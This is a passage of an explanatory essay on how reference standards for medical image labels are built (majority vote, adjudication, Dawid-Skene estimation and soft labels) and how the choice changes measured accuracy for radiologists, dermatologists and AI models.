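The study's biggest weakness is that it has no direct evidence of false alarms. Nearly all the diagnosed patients (92.6%) received antibiotics, and when a treated patient gets better, it's often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia.

Chan and colleagues calculate each radiologist's false alarms from their diagnoses and misses. If patients reach radiologists at random, every radiologist's patients should have the same rate of pneumonia, S. Subtracting a radiologist's misses from S gives the pneumonias found, and subtracting those from all the radiologist's pneumonia diagnoses gives the false alarms. But S isn't in the records. The estimate of 5.1% depends on the bell curves in the model, and without them the data only show that S is between 1.5% and 7.3%.

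The share of diagnoses that are false alarms depends heavily on S. In the model, the average radiologist diagnoses pneumonia in about 10.6% of patients and misses it in about 1%. About 61% of the diagnoses are false alarms if S is 5.1%, compared with about 95% at the lower limit for S and about 40% at the upper limit. The finding that radiologists who diagnose more also miss more doesn't depend on S. The 6.71 figure, the skill and caution shares, and the simulated policies depend on the model.

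The count of missed pneumonias is uncertain too, because it depends on patients returning to a VHA facility and on the second doctor diagnosing them correctly. The results were similar when the team looked only at heavy users of the VHA, and when it counted only pneumonias that led to a hospital admission. But even a hospital diagnosis can be uncertain. CIDRAP's *VA study finds diagnostic uncertainty is common with pneumonia* reports that, in another study of veterans hospitalized and treated for pneumonia, the diagnosis changed between the emergency department and discharge for more than half of the patients. The later diagnosis is therefore an imperfect reference standard like the others, although it has the advantage of drawing on new evidence about the patient.

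"Skill" also covers more than eyesight and training. The emergency doctor makes the diagnosis together with the radiologist, so a radiologist who sees the patch but describes it badly would appear less skilled. Effort probably also matters. The more skilled radiologists were older on average, read more chest X-rays, spent longer on their reports and wrote shorter ones. A preference in the model may actually reflect a mistake, since a radiologist who overestimates their own skill will choose the wrong threshold.

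Chan and colleagues didn't train a model to read the X-rays, so we can only infer what one would learn from these diagnoses. A model that learned to copy the average VHA diagnosis would presumably pick up the less skilled radiologists' extra false alarms, along with a preference for false alarms over misses that nobody had chosen for it. If raters took long reports to be careful ones, they might also reward the style of the less skilled radiologists.

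### Estimating error rates without outcomes

Most sets of labels come with no record of what happened next. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates anyway, using only the pattern of their answers. They had in mind patient records, where several doctors may note down different answers from the same patient. Applied to X-rays and a yes-or-no question about pneumonia, the method goes like this:

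1. Make a first guess at the probability that each film shows pneumonia, such as the share of readers who said yes.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and work out each reader's sensitivity and specificity and the overall share of films with pneumonia.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability for each film, giving more weight to the answers of accurate readers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

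This is an example of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure". It produces a soft label for every film and a set of error rates for every reader.

The third step can overturn a majority vote. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with three raters and two categories, which could just as well be pneumonia and no pneumonia. Suppose 20% of films show pneumonia. The first two readers say yes to a film and the third says no. If there is pneumonia, the first reader says yes 75% of the time, the second says yes 65% of the time, and the third says no only 10% of the time. If there isn't, the first two still say yes 40% and 30% of the time, and the third says no 80% of the time. The two explanations then have these weights:

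pneumonia: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

no pneumonia: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

Despite the two votes for pneumonia, its probability is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%. This is partly because few films show pneumonia. But even if half of them did, the probability would still be only 34%, because the third reader so rarely misses a case.

The method can infer readers' accuracy from their agreement because it assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, they make their errors independently. The patient's condition is then the only reason for readers to agree more often than chance, so a reader who often agrees with several others is probably responding to it. With three readers, there are seven unknowns: each reader's sensitivity and specificity, plus the share of films with pneumonia. Their answers can form eight patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent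 numbers, just enough to solve for the unknowns. With two readers, there are five unknowns but only three independent numbers. Most of the CheXthought films used to calculate the kappas had exactly two readings, so the method would be hard to apply to them without further assumptions.

With enough readings, the method can use readers who would be rejected on a simple agreement score. A reader who says yes too often may agree poorly with colleagues, but a no from that reader is informative. The method gives no weight to a reader who answers at random. Passonneau and Carpenter tried it on the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 paid online workers labelling each one. It produced confident labels for most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. But that confidence depends on the assumption that the workers' errors were independent.

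The same calculation works with diagnostic tests in place of readers, according to the guide to the statistical software Stan. Later versions of the method also estimate each item's difficulty, or remove people who seem to be guessing.

Mwaniki, Kamanu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Machine Learning Methods Incorporating Individual Reader Annotations*, used a related idea, that separate readings contain information that is lost in a final label. Eighteen readers sorted 4,172 chest X-rays of children with severe pneumonia in seven countries into five categories. The first two readers of a film agreed only 44% of the time. The team trained one neural network to predict the final label and another to predict each reader's answer, then averaged the second network's 18 predictions. The average was 61% accurate, compared with 59% for the network that predicted the final label directly. With two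 other network sizes, averaging improved accuracy by one and three percentage points on the same test films. These gains are small, and the average gave every reader equal weight, whereas Dawid and Skene's method would have given more weight to the accurate ones. The final labels also came from the same group of readers, so any errors they shared would count as correct answers.

### When the errors are shared

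The Dawid-Skene method fails when readers make the same errors, and its output gives no sign of the failure. In another example, 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. In 60 of the 100, the patch is easy to see, and each of three readers independently finds it 90% of the time. In the other 40, it is so faint that the readers treat the film like a healthy patient's. Each reader's true sensitivity is therefore about 55%.

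The readers' answers would look the same as if only 60 patients had pneumonia and every reader had a sensitivity of 90%, so the method would report those figures. It would also give most of the 40 overlooked patients a very low probability of pneumonia. Adding more readers of the same kind would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

Raters do share errors of this kind. Passonneau and Carpenter recall a project in which annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same hard ones, which raised their agreement. The method also fails if too many raters are wrong most of the time, because the data then fit equally well with the true and false answers swapped.

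Patient outcomes can reveal errors that go unnoticed when readers agree. The VHA study needed only one radiologist per film, and some of the 40 patients in the example would have come back within ten days with a diagnosis. But the VHA records contain no direct evidence of false alarms, whereas the Dawid-Skene method estimates them for every reader, provided that the readers' errors are independent.

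Even with data on patients' outcomes, it isn't obvious how to count a pneumonia that every radiologist misses. Chan and colleagues' model would probably include it in the 2.6%, the pneumonias that nobody could have seen on the first X-ray. But if that X-ray did show a faint patch, the radiologists all made the same error, and the model would not count it as one.

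## Retinal photographs graded by vote and by discussion

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness, but doctors can treat it if they catch it early. Screening programmes therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and readers grade the photographs as showing no disease or mild, moderate, severe or proliferative disease. The earliest sign is a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a vessel wall that looks like a red dot. An eye with only microaneurysms has mild disease. A small haemorrhage (a bleed) can also look like a red dot, but it raises the grade to moderate, the level at which a patient needs to see a specialist.

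Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared two reference standards for retinal photographs, one set by a vote among readers and the other by discussion among the same readers.

### Three specialists, first alone and then together

Three retina specialists graded the photographs separately. They then met and discussed each photograph they had disagreed on until they settled on a grade. The comparison covers 1,813 photographs that were clear enough to grade.

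The specialists working alone had sensitivities of 74.4% to 82.1% for moderate or worse disease when measured against the final grades, and their majority vote had a sensitivity of 88.1%. Specificity was above 99% for each specialist and for the vote.

| Final grade | Photographs | Vote gave the same grade | Vote was lower | Vote was higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,478 | 1,469 | – | 9 |
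| Mild | 125 | 62 | 58 | 5 |
| Moderate | 144 | 118 | 25 | 1 |
| Severe | 50 | 36 | 13 | 1 |
| Proliferative | 16 | 15 | 1 | – |

The final grade differed from the vote on 113 photographs and was higher on 97 of them. The graders had voted "no disease" for 58 of the 125 eyes with a final grade of mild, and for 22 of the 144 with a final grade of moderate.

Even so, the kappa between the vote and the final grades was 0.91. This version of kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the grades, so mistaking mild disease for none counts a sixteenth as much as mistaking proliferative disease for none. It can therefore be high even if a vote misses nearly half of the mild cases.

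The specialists supplied both the votes and the standard, so these sensitivities measure how often their first answers matched their later ones. They had no reason to revisit photographs they had all agreed on, so the discussion couldn't correct errors that all three shared.

Three ophthalmologists from outside the panel graded the same photographs. Their sensitivities were 74.9% to 76.4% alone and 83.8% by vote. A retina specialist then went through the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' vote differed from the panel's final grade, and gave a likely reason for each:

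- In 69 cases (36%), the reason was a missed microaneurysm. The panel's grade was higher in 63 of these.
- In 39 cases (20%), the readers disagreed about whether a mark was an artefact, such as a speck of dust on the lens. The panel's grade was lower in 33 of these, mostly because the ophthalmologists had taken an artefact for disease.
- In 30 cases (16%), they disagreed about whether a dot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage. The panel's grade was higher in 16 and lower in 14.

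Missed microaneurysms are differences in detection. The other two groups are mostly differences in definition, since both sides saw a mark but disagreed about what it was. These are one specialist's judgements, but they fit the directions of the changes well.

### When a majority misses more than one reader

Suppose a lesion is so faint that each reader has a 40% chance of spotting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of three readers spot it is:

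3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 0.35

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that adding independent voters makes a majority more likely to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and less likely if each is right less than half the time. If each reader spots a lesion 80% of the time, a majority of three finds it about 90% of the time. If each spots it only 40% of the time, a majority of three does worse than one reader, and the chance that at least five of nine readers spot it is only 27%.

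Each of the three retina specialists detected well over half of the cases of moderate or worse disease. If their errors had been independent and the cases equally hard, their vote would have detected about 87%, close to the actual 88.1%. Of the 125 eyes with a final grade of mild, the vote found disease in only 67 (54%). Three equally good, independent readers would get that result if each found disease in about 53% of these eyes, and at that level extra voters add almost nothing. Some of the lesions were presumably obvious and others very faint, and a larger panel's vote would have missed the faint ones more often.

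One alternative is to count a lesion as present if any reader reports it. This finds more lesions but also collects every reader's false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 eyes have the faint lesion, and each reader also sees a lesion in 5% of the healthy eyes:

| Rule | Lesions found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 40 | 45 |
| Majority of three | 35 | 7 |
| Any of three | 78 | 128 |

In a discussion, readers can start from everything that any of them reported and discard the false alarms after a second look. If they recognise a real lesion once a colleague points to it, they could keep nearly all of the 78 lesions and few of the 128 false alarms. But they would never discuss the roughly 22 lesions that nobody had reported.

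Duggan and colleagues tried all three rules on chest X-rays. Their two panels did not communicate, so the agreement between them shows how reproducible each rule is. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works even when the group of readers changes.

| Finding | One reader from each panel | Majority vote | Any reader | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
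| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Oedema | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The any-reader rule worked best for fractures, where readers disagreed about detection. It worked badly for airspace opacity, because most of those disputes were over what counts as opacity. Discussion helped most with oedema but slightly lowered agreement on nodules, because one panel increasingly answered "hedge" where it might have said "absent", and the analysis counted a hedge as "present".

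Based on these results, Duggan and colleagues recommend the any-reader rule for fractures, and clear thresholds followed by discussion for oedema and enlarged hearts. For opacities and nodules, they think a vote may be enough, but that readers may need another kind of scan. These recommendations rest on agreement between readers, not on accuracy.

### An improvement that the vote concealed

Krause and colleagues also built a model to grade the photographs. They trained it on more than 1.6 million images with unadjudicated grades from a screening programme's own readers and from ophthalmologists. They used a further 3,737 images, with adjudicated grades from retina specialists, only for tuning, which means choosing settings such as the model's design and input resolution.

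An earlier model had used images of 299 × 299 pixels, in which a microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less. At 779 × 779, it would fill nearly seven. When the team scored the model on mild or worse disease against the specialists' vote, raising the resolution improved the AUC by less than 0.01. When they used the adjudicated grades instead, raising the resolution improved the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984, with most of the gain reached by about 450 × 450 pixels. A team with only the vote could reasonably have decided that higher resolution wasn't worth the extra computing.

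The likely reason is that a model given sharper images starts to find microaneurysms that most of the specialists missed, and these count as false alarms against the vote. On the 1,813 photographs in the earlier table, even a model that gave one score to every eye with a final grade of diseased and another to every eye with a final grade of healthy would have an AUC of only about 0.96 against the vote.

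Some improvements were still visible when the model was scored against the vote. For moderate or worse disease, higher resolution raised the earlier model's AUC from 0.952 to 0.978 against the vote and from 0.942 to 0.960 against the adjudicated grades, so the gain was larger against the vote. The reference standard determines which improvements developers can see, and those that depend on signs most readers miss are the most likely to go undetected when the standard is a vote.

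These scores are from 2017 and provide little evidence of what current models can do. They also don't show whether training on adjudicated grades produces a better model, a question the team left for future work. Krause and colleagues credit the small adjudicated set with much of their final model's improvement. But that model also had more training images and a newer design, and the team did not compare it with one tuned on grades decided by vote.

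Random misses may do less harm in training than in testing. If readers report a faint lesion 40% of the time when it is present and in only 5% of healthy eyes, a model trained on many single grades can learn to score eyes with faint lesions higher than healthy ones. Developers can then set a low threshold to catch the faint lesions. The final model had a sensitivity of 97.1% and a specificity of 92.3% for moderate or worse disease, at a threshold the team chose to catch as many cases as possible. But a low threshold wouldn't catch lesions that readers never report, because the model would learn to score those eyes as healthy.

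*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), a study of text, found a much larger effect of the reference standard. Annotators and GPT-5 both looked for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. When Cecil and Freedman used only the passages on which all the annotators agreed, 2% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged counted as errors. When medical experts adjudicated the disputed passages, including those where GPT-5 disagreed with the annotators, 90% counted as errors.

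The annotators had agreed on an error in only six passages. GPT-5 flagged five of those, but nearly everything else it flagged counted as a false alarm. The 90% somewhat overstates GPT-5's performance, because its own flags helped decide which passages the experts reviewed, and new runs of the same model did less well. Still, a single annotator found only about 21% of the errors in the adjudicated standard. If three such annotators worked independently and all the errors were equally hard to find, their majority vote would find about 11%.

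### How far to trust a consensus

Besides pointing out lesions to one another, the retina specialists found that the written definitions left grey areas, such as whether an eye with many haemorrhages was moderate or severe. Many of their disputes ended once they agreed on more precise definitions. They said afterwards that they had been more exact than doctors usually are in everyday practice.

Part of the gain from discussion therefore comes from agreeing on a new convention. A specialist who had answered "moderate" under one reasonable reading of the scale could be wrong under the definition that the panel later adopted. The ophthalmologists were graded by the same definitions, though they took no part in the discussions. Missing a microaneurysm, however, is an error under any definition. Krause and colleagues don't separate the two effects, but the large share of missed microaneurysms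 suggests that much of the gain was a real improvement in accuracy.

The clearest example of a convention is the grading of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. The specialists looked for hard exudates, yellowish deposits left by leaking vessels. Some at first counted deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of vision (a disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye). The panel settled on one disc diameter for the test photographs, but the two-diameter rule still applied to the tuning photographs. The same eye could therefore be positive in one set and negative in the other. Both rules rely on an indirect sign, since measuring the swelling directly usually requires a stereoscopic photograph or a cross-sectional scan.

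Published rules allow such differences. *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) applied three published sets of referral rules to 927 retinal images whose lesions other researchers had already marked. Only 310 images got a definite decision under all three. Gaps and overlaps in the rules explain some of the rest, and incomplete markings may too. In one of the image collections, the same photograph appears twice with different grades.

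A panel may also follow its most confident member. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) first watched three sleep technologists discuss overnight recordings in person. The discussion sometimes favoured the most dominant people, or those who seemed most expert, and a video call had similar problems. The team then built a website where experts reviewed disputed cases one at a time under pseudonyms. They had to cite a rule from the official guidelines for each answer and could add a comment.

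Twelve panels of three experts used the website to sort 30-second stretches of recording into five stages of sleep. They disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 stretches. After three rounds, 1,667 of the disputes (37%) remained. Each expert had only one turn to reconsider, so more time might have settled some of these. But a panel that had to agree would have given every stretch a single label, which wouldn't show whether the experts had been convinced or had given in.

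Disputes were most likely to last when the experts disagreed about whether a feature, such as slow brain waves, was present. Adjudication also changed the results for patients, reducing the share of sleep classed as rapid eye movement (REM) sleep by up to 7.5 percentage points. The experts trusted the new results more, but the study had no independent way to check them.

Krause and colleagues' specialists met face to face, so confidence or seniority could have influenced them too. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (2019), Ali, Basham and colleagues gave the same 499 retinal photographs to five panels of three specialists. One panel met in person, and the other four reviewed disputed photographs remotely, one reader at a time. The remote panels' grades agreed with the in-person panel's with kappas of 0.92 to 0.96, which is somewhat reassuring about the effect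 of meeting face to face. The two remote panels that used a form listing individual features needed fewer rounds to agree.

Four separate panels probably wouldn't have matched the in-person grades so well if one forceful speaker had been deciding them. But the match was measured by weighted kappa, which was 0.91 even when the vote missed nearly half of the mild cases, so the panels may still have differed over many faint lesions. Duggan and colleagues' chest X-ray panels show that agreement within a panel can hide a difference between panels. Discussion resolved 88% of the disagreements within two rounds, but the two panels settled on different thresholds, and one still reported 25 to 66 more positives than the other for each of five findings.

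Two studies suggest that discussion also conveys useful information, as well as social pressure. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, found that discussion can make online workers more accurate at classifying texts. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten eye-care professionals who weren't specialists saw which difficult cases they had got wrong. Those who could also read the specialists' discussions better understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis. The discussions would also have taught them the specialists' conventions, including any mistaken ones.

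Discussion can't help a panel find what the photograph doesn't show. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets that developers used to test AI systems on images of the eye. In most of them, experienced readers set the reference standard from the same image the AI was given. Only a small subset used an eye examination or a different kind of imaging. If a model and a panel both work from one flat photograph, they can agree perfectly and both miss a swollen retina.

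### Choosing which photographs to discuss

Discussion takes specialists' time, and disputes are common. For *Development and Application of a Standardized Testset*, groups of three ophthalmologists graded 6,327 retinal photographs. They were unanimous on 58%, split two to one on 37%, and gave three different answers on 4%. All the graders had passed an entrance exam that two-thirds of candidates failed.

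In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, researchers tested each reader against the other two and dropped the cases on which those two disagreed. This leaves the easier photographs and probably makes everyone look more accurate. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, the readers looked at one another's labels and graded the disputed photographs again, and a senior ophthalmologist settled any disagreements that remained. Every photograph therefore gets a grade, but the grades for the hardest ones are one person's opinion.

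*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with the readers of a national screening programme. If the two gave a photograph the same grade and it had not gone to adjudication, that grade became the reference standard, even if both were wrong. The team behind the 6,327 photographs checked for shared errors by sending 369 of the unanimous photographs, about a tenth, for another inspection. Even a sample this small can show how often readers make the same mistake.

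Another option is to predict which photographs readers will dispute. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, measured disagreement as the chance that two random draws from a photograph's grades would differ:

disagreement = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₅²)

Here p₁ to p₅ are the shares of readers who chose each of the five grades. If two readers say "mild" and one says "moderate", the disagreement is 1 − (4/9 + 1/9), or about 0.44.

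A model can estimate this number by predicting the five shares and then applying the formula. Raghu and colleagues prove that this overestimates disagreement when doctors have information about the patient that the model isn't given. Suppose two patients have photographs that look the same, but one patient's history leads every doctor to say "mild" and the other's leads every doctor to say "moderate". The model can only predict an even split, which gives a disagreement of 0.5, even though the doctors agreed about each patient. A model trained to predict disagreement directly would learn to predict zero.

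The direct method was also slightly better in practice. It distinguished photographs with high disagreement from those with low disagreement with an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the best version of the indirect method. It also did better on artificially blurred everyday images, where nobody had extra information, so the proof can't fully explain its advantage.

The team then took photographs with an adjudicated grade and, typically, more than ten individual grades, and ranked them by how far the individual grades were from the adjudicated one. The direct model's ranking was about as close to this ranking as one based on five doctors' grades. The comparison favours the doctors, because their ranking used the adjudicated grade and the model's did not. The result is much stronger evidence than CheXthought offers for its X-ray predictor, because it shows that the model can pick out individual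 disputed images.

Even among photographs that most doctors graded as healthy, the model distinguished those the panel graded as diseased from the rest with an AUC of 0.85. A screening programme could use these scores to send a photograph for discussion even when its own two or three readers agree. But the model learned from cases where at least one doctor had given a different grade, so it has no obvious way to recognise a lesion that doctors always overlook.

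## Skin photographs on which dermatologists disagree

The retina specialists chose among five grades, but a dermatologist looking at a photograph of a rash or a dark spot may have to choose among several hundred conditions. Dermatologists often can't settle on one without examining the patient or taking a biopsy, so they write a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions they consider possible, with the most likely first. Developers who want one correct answer per photograph have to merge these lists.

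Many developers merge dermatologists' diagnoses with a method from *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019). Each dermatologist lists up to three conditions, which get weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 in order. Developers add up the weights for each condition and divide by the total, and the resulting shares form a soft label. For testing, they usually keep only the condition with the largest share. When two panels of three dermatologists judged the same cases, their merged top answers matched 71% of the time, compared with 58% for two single dermatologists. Merging makes the answer more repeatable, but a different panel would still have changed nearly three answers in ten.

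The weights are a convention, so a doctor who is 95% sure of eczema and adds psoriasis for completeness still gives psoriasis a third of their total weight. A doctor who lists three conditions contributes a total weight of 1.83, while one who names a single condition contributes 1, so the less decided doctor has more influence on the soft label.

### One spot, three lists

Suppose three dermatologists see a photograph of a small dark red spot. They consider whether it is a haemangioma (a harmless growth of blood vessels), a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole.

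| | Haemangioma | Melanoma | Mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist 1 | 1 | 1/2 | – |
| Dermatologist 2 | – | 1 | 1/2 |
| Dermatologist 3 | 1 | – | 1/2 |
| Total | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Soft label | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The merged answer is haemangioma. A model that answers "melanoma" scores 0, the same as one that answers "ringworm". A simple alternative is to score each answer by its share of the soft label, which would give "melanoma" 0.33.

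Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, go a step further and treat the soft label itself as uncertain, since three other dermatologists might have written different lists. One version of their method works like this:

1. Build a spread of possible soft labels around the merged one, using a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1). A number for how far to trust the doctors sets how wide the spread is.
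2. Draw many soft labels from it at random.
3. For each draw, treat the condition with the largest share as the truth, and mark the model right if that condition is among its answers.
4. Average the marks over all the draws and all the cases.

They call the result uncertainty-adjusted accuracy. In the example, a trust of 9 treats the evidence as if nine doctors had each named one condition, with four choosing haemangioma, three melanoma and two mole. Haemangioma then comes top in 58% of draws, melanoma in 30% and mole in 12%. At a trust of 90, haemangioma comes top in about 88%. With unlimited trust, every draw is the same and the score equals ordinary accuracy.

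| Model's answer | Score against the merged answer | Score against the soft label | Uncertainty-adjusted score (trust of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemangioma | 1 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Melanoma | 0 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Haemangioma or mole | 1 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Haemangioma or melanoma | 1 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

The last two rows matter most for a patient. A model that mentions the possible cancer scores no better against the merged answer than one that leaves it out.

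Stutz and colleagues show a real case in which six dermatologists' lists of possible diagnoses, once merged, put haemangioma ahead of melanoma. Two models both had haemangioma among their top three answers, so both would get full marks against the top merged diagnosis, but only the second also listed melanoma. The first model's uncertainty-adjusted score was 0.52 and the second's was 0.99. Treating each dermatologist's list as a series of random picks instead gave scores of 0.70 and 1. The penalty for omitting melanoma therefore depends a good deal on how the lists are modelled.

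### How far the scores move

The full test had 1,939 cases, 419 possible conditions and four classifiers. For at least a quarter of the cases, it was significantly uncertain which condition should rank first. At a medium level of trust, accuracy varied by up to 4% between the best and worst of 1,000 draws. A typical draw would be closer to the average than these extremes, but competing models often differ by less than 4%. Stutz and colleagues also found that scores against the merged answer were usually too high. Nobody knows the right level of trust, so they give results for a range of levels.

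The scores fell much further when a classifier's top two or three conditions had to match the doctors' top two or three. The best-ranked classifier also changed. The team had trained all four classifiers on soft labels, but the usual way of choosing between them uses only the merged top diagnosis.

The method adjusts for the chance that another panel would answer differently but, as Stutz and colleagues acknowledge, not for photographs that don't show enough to settle the diagnosis. Adding more doctors would make this problem worse. If a thousand dermatologists split 60 to 40, the draws would hardly vary, and a model that named the more popular condition would get nearly full marks. Inconclusive photographs may be common. When two dermatologists reviewed some of the most uncertain cases with the team, they attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images,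 and only a little to mistakes. The review was informal, but it suggests that a larger panel wouldn't resolve many of the disagreements.

### Experts who score like guessers

When doctors split on a case, even a good doctor will often fail to match the majority. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect on test scores in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*. Suppose three of five doctors say yes to a finding, and the majority sets the reference standard. A sixth doctor who resembles the others would have an expected accuracy of about 60% on such cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On 100 of these cases, the doctor has almost no chance of getting 80 or more right. If nine doctors in ten agree, the doctor's expected accuracy rises to 90%, while the coin toss stays at 50%.

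One study compared AI models with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, which five other radiologists had labelled. For tubes, pacemakers and similar devices, the three radiologists were 98% accurate on films where the five labels agreed, and Gemini 3 was 72% accurate. On films where the labels split three to two, the radiologists were 67% accurate and Gemini 3 was 62% accurate, so the model's weakness was hard to see.

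Another of their examples, on enlarged hearts, is weaker. Gemini 3 almost matched the radiologists overall but fell far behind on the films with unanimous labels, with an F1 score of 0.35 against 0.70. (F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct.) But only about six of those 162 films showed an enlarged heart, so a few mistakes could account for the gap.

Elangovan and colleagues advise researchers to report results separately for each level of agreement. That seems right, as long as the report includes the disputed cases, since those patients may most need a good answer. Their argument also depends on the majority defining the truth. If a biopsy defines it instead, an expert could do much better than chance on cases that divide other experts. Elangovan and colleagues say that soft labels have the same problem. This is plausible if every case in the test is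 evenly split, but in a mixed test, a model that could tell which cases were disputed should match the soft labels better than one that couldn't.

Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, tested dermatologists and models on photographs that members of the public had taken of their own skin. Three dermatologists had each listed diagnoses for every photograph. Dolphin and Knowles held out one dermatologist's list, merged the other two with the usual weights, and scored both the held-out dermatologist and the models against the result. Doing this for each dermatologist on 78 cases gave 234 comparisons.

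On the strictest measure, the first diagnosis had to match the merged top diagnosis. Dermatologists met this standard 28.6% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash, the best of three cheaper models, met it 29.1% of the time. On the loosest measure, at least one diagnosis on the list had to appear on either of the other two lists. Dermatologists met this standard 74.4% of the time, compared with 68.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

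A score of 28.6% is low but far above chance, since a random choice among the 370 categories would be right about once in 370 tries. The strict measure also still distinguished between models, as GPT-4o-mini scored only 17.1%. However, 78 cases are too few to be sure of either the tie or the six-point gap. The public data combine the three dermatologists' lists, and Dolphin and Knowles could separate them for only 78 of 318 usable cases. Those 78 were harder than average, and most had longer and less confident lists.

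The models' confidence in their first diagnosis averaged just over 4 out of 5 and was almost unrelated to the dermatologists' confidence about the same case (correlations of 0.05 to 0.18). A developer who sent only the models' low-confidence answers to a specialist would therefore miss many of the photographs that the dermatologists found hard.

### Errors that a biopsy can expose

The comparisons so far measure opinions against other opinions. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, had better evidence of the correct diagnoses. They trained 25 neural networks to sort dermatoscopic images into eight diagnoses. These images are close-ups taken with an instrument that shows structures below the surface of the skin. They trained each of five network designs on five different splits of the data, so that every image was used for testing at some point.

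All the networks failed on the same 823 images. If each network had made its errors at random, they would all have failed on about three of the same images at most. But the networks had learned from much the same data, which could have caused them to make the same mistakes. The team therefore asked six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, to diagnose 190 of the 823 images and 80 that every network had got right.

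| | Difficult images | Control images |
|---|---|---|
| Majority diagnosis matched the label | 45 of 152 (29.6%) | 49 of 74 (66.2%) |
| Kappa between diagnosis and label | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Kappa among the dermatologists | 0.275 | 0.456 |

The table's first row covers only images for which the dermatologists reached a majority diagnosis. The difficult ones included 58 melanomas. The majority diagnosis was melanoma for 31 of them and ordinary mole for 18.

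Wrong labels could produce the same pattern, since networks and dermatologists would both seem to fail on a mislabelled image. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for 254 difficult images, and 245 of those labels were based on examining tissue under a microscope. Wrong labels therefore probably don't explain most of the failures, though they may explain some. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, found label errors and near-duplicate images in collections from the same source. Specialists can also disagree about tissue. In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six specialists classified skin tumours from tissue slides, and the researchers left evenly split cases out of some accuracy figures because the truth "ultimately remained unclear".

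The dermatologists flagged only 18 of the 270 images as blurred or otherwise poor, too few to explain 107 wrong majority diagnoses, although Cino and colleagues name poor image quality as a main cause. The comparison with the control images also makes the difficult ones look more unusual than they are, because every network got the control images right, and such images are easier than average.

General-purpose models also make shared errors. In *From ABCD to AI*, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 all called the same 20 malignant lesions benign, which was 40% of the malignant lesions in the test. All three called the same benign lesion malignant in one case.

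### Is disagreement information or ignorance?

Many researchers object to merging labels at all. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue that many people's answers show "the range of reasonable interpretations", which a single label hides. They also claim that, outside mathematics, truth is relative and has most to do with consensus. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) describes the results of majority voting as artificial data that don't reflect real ambiguity. Valerio Basile, Federico Cabitza and colleagues developed a similar position, known as perspectivism, in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021). Perspectivists want developers to keep each person's answers and use them in training and testing. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data labelling and called it a fallacy to treat disagreement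 as technical noise.

The obvious reply is that a lesion is either malignant or not, so if three dermatologists in ten say melanoma, the split measures only what the dermatologists don't know. Cino and colleagues' results support this reply. The majority was usually wrong on the difficult images and mistook 18 melanomas for moles, so a soft label made from the same votes would usually have favoured a wrong diagnosis.

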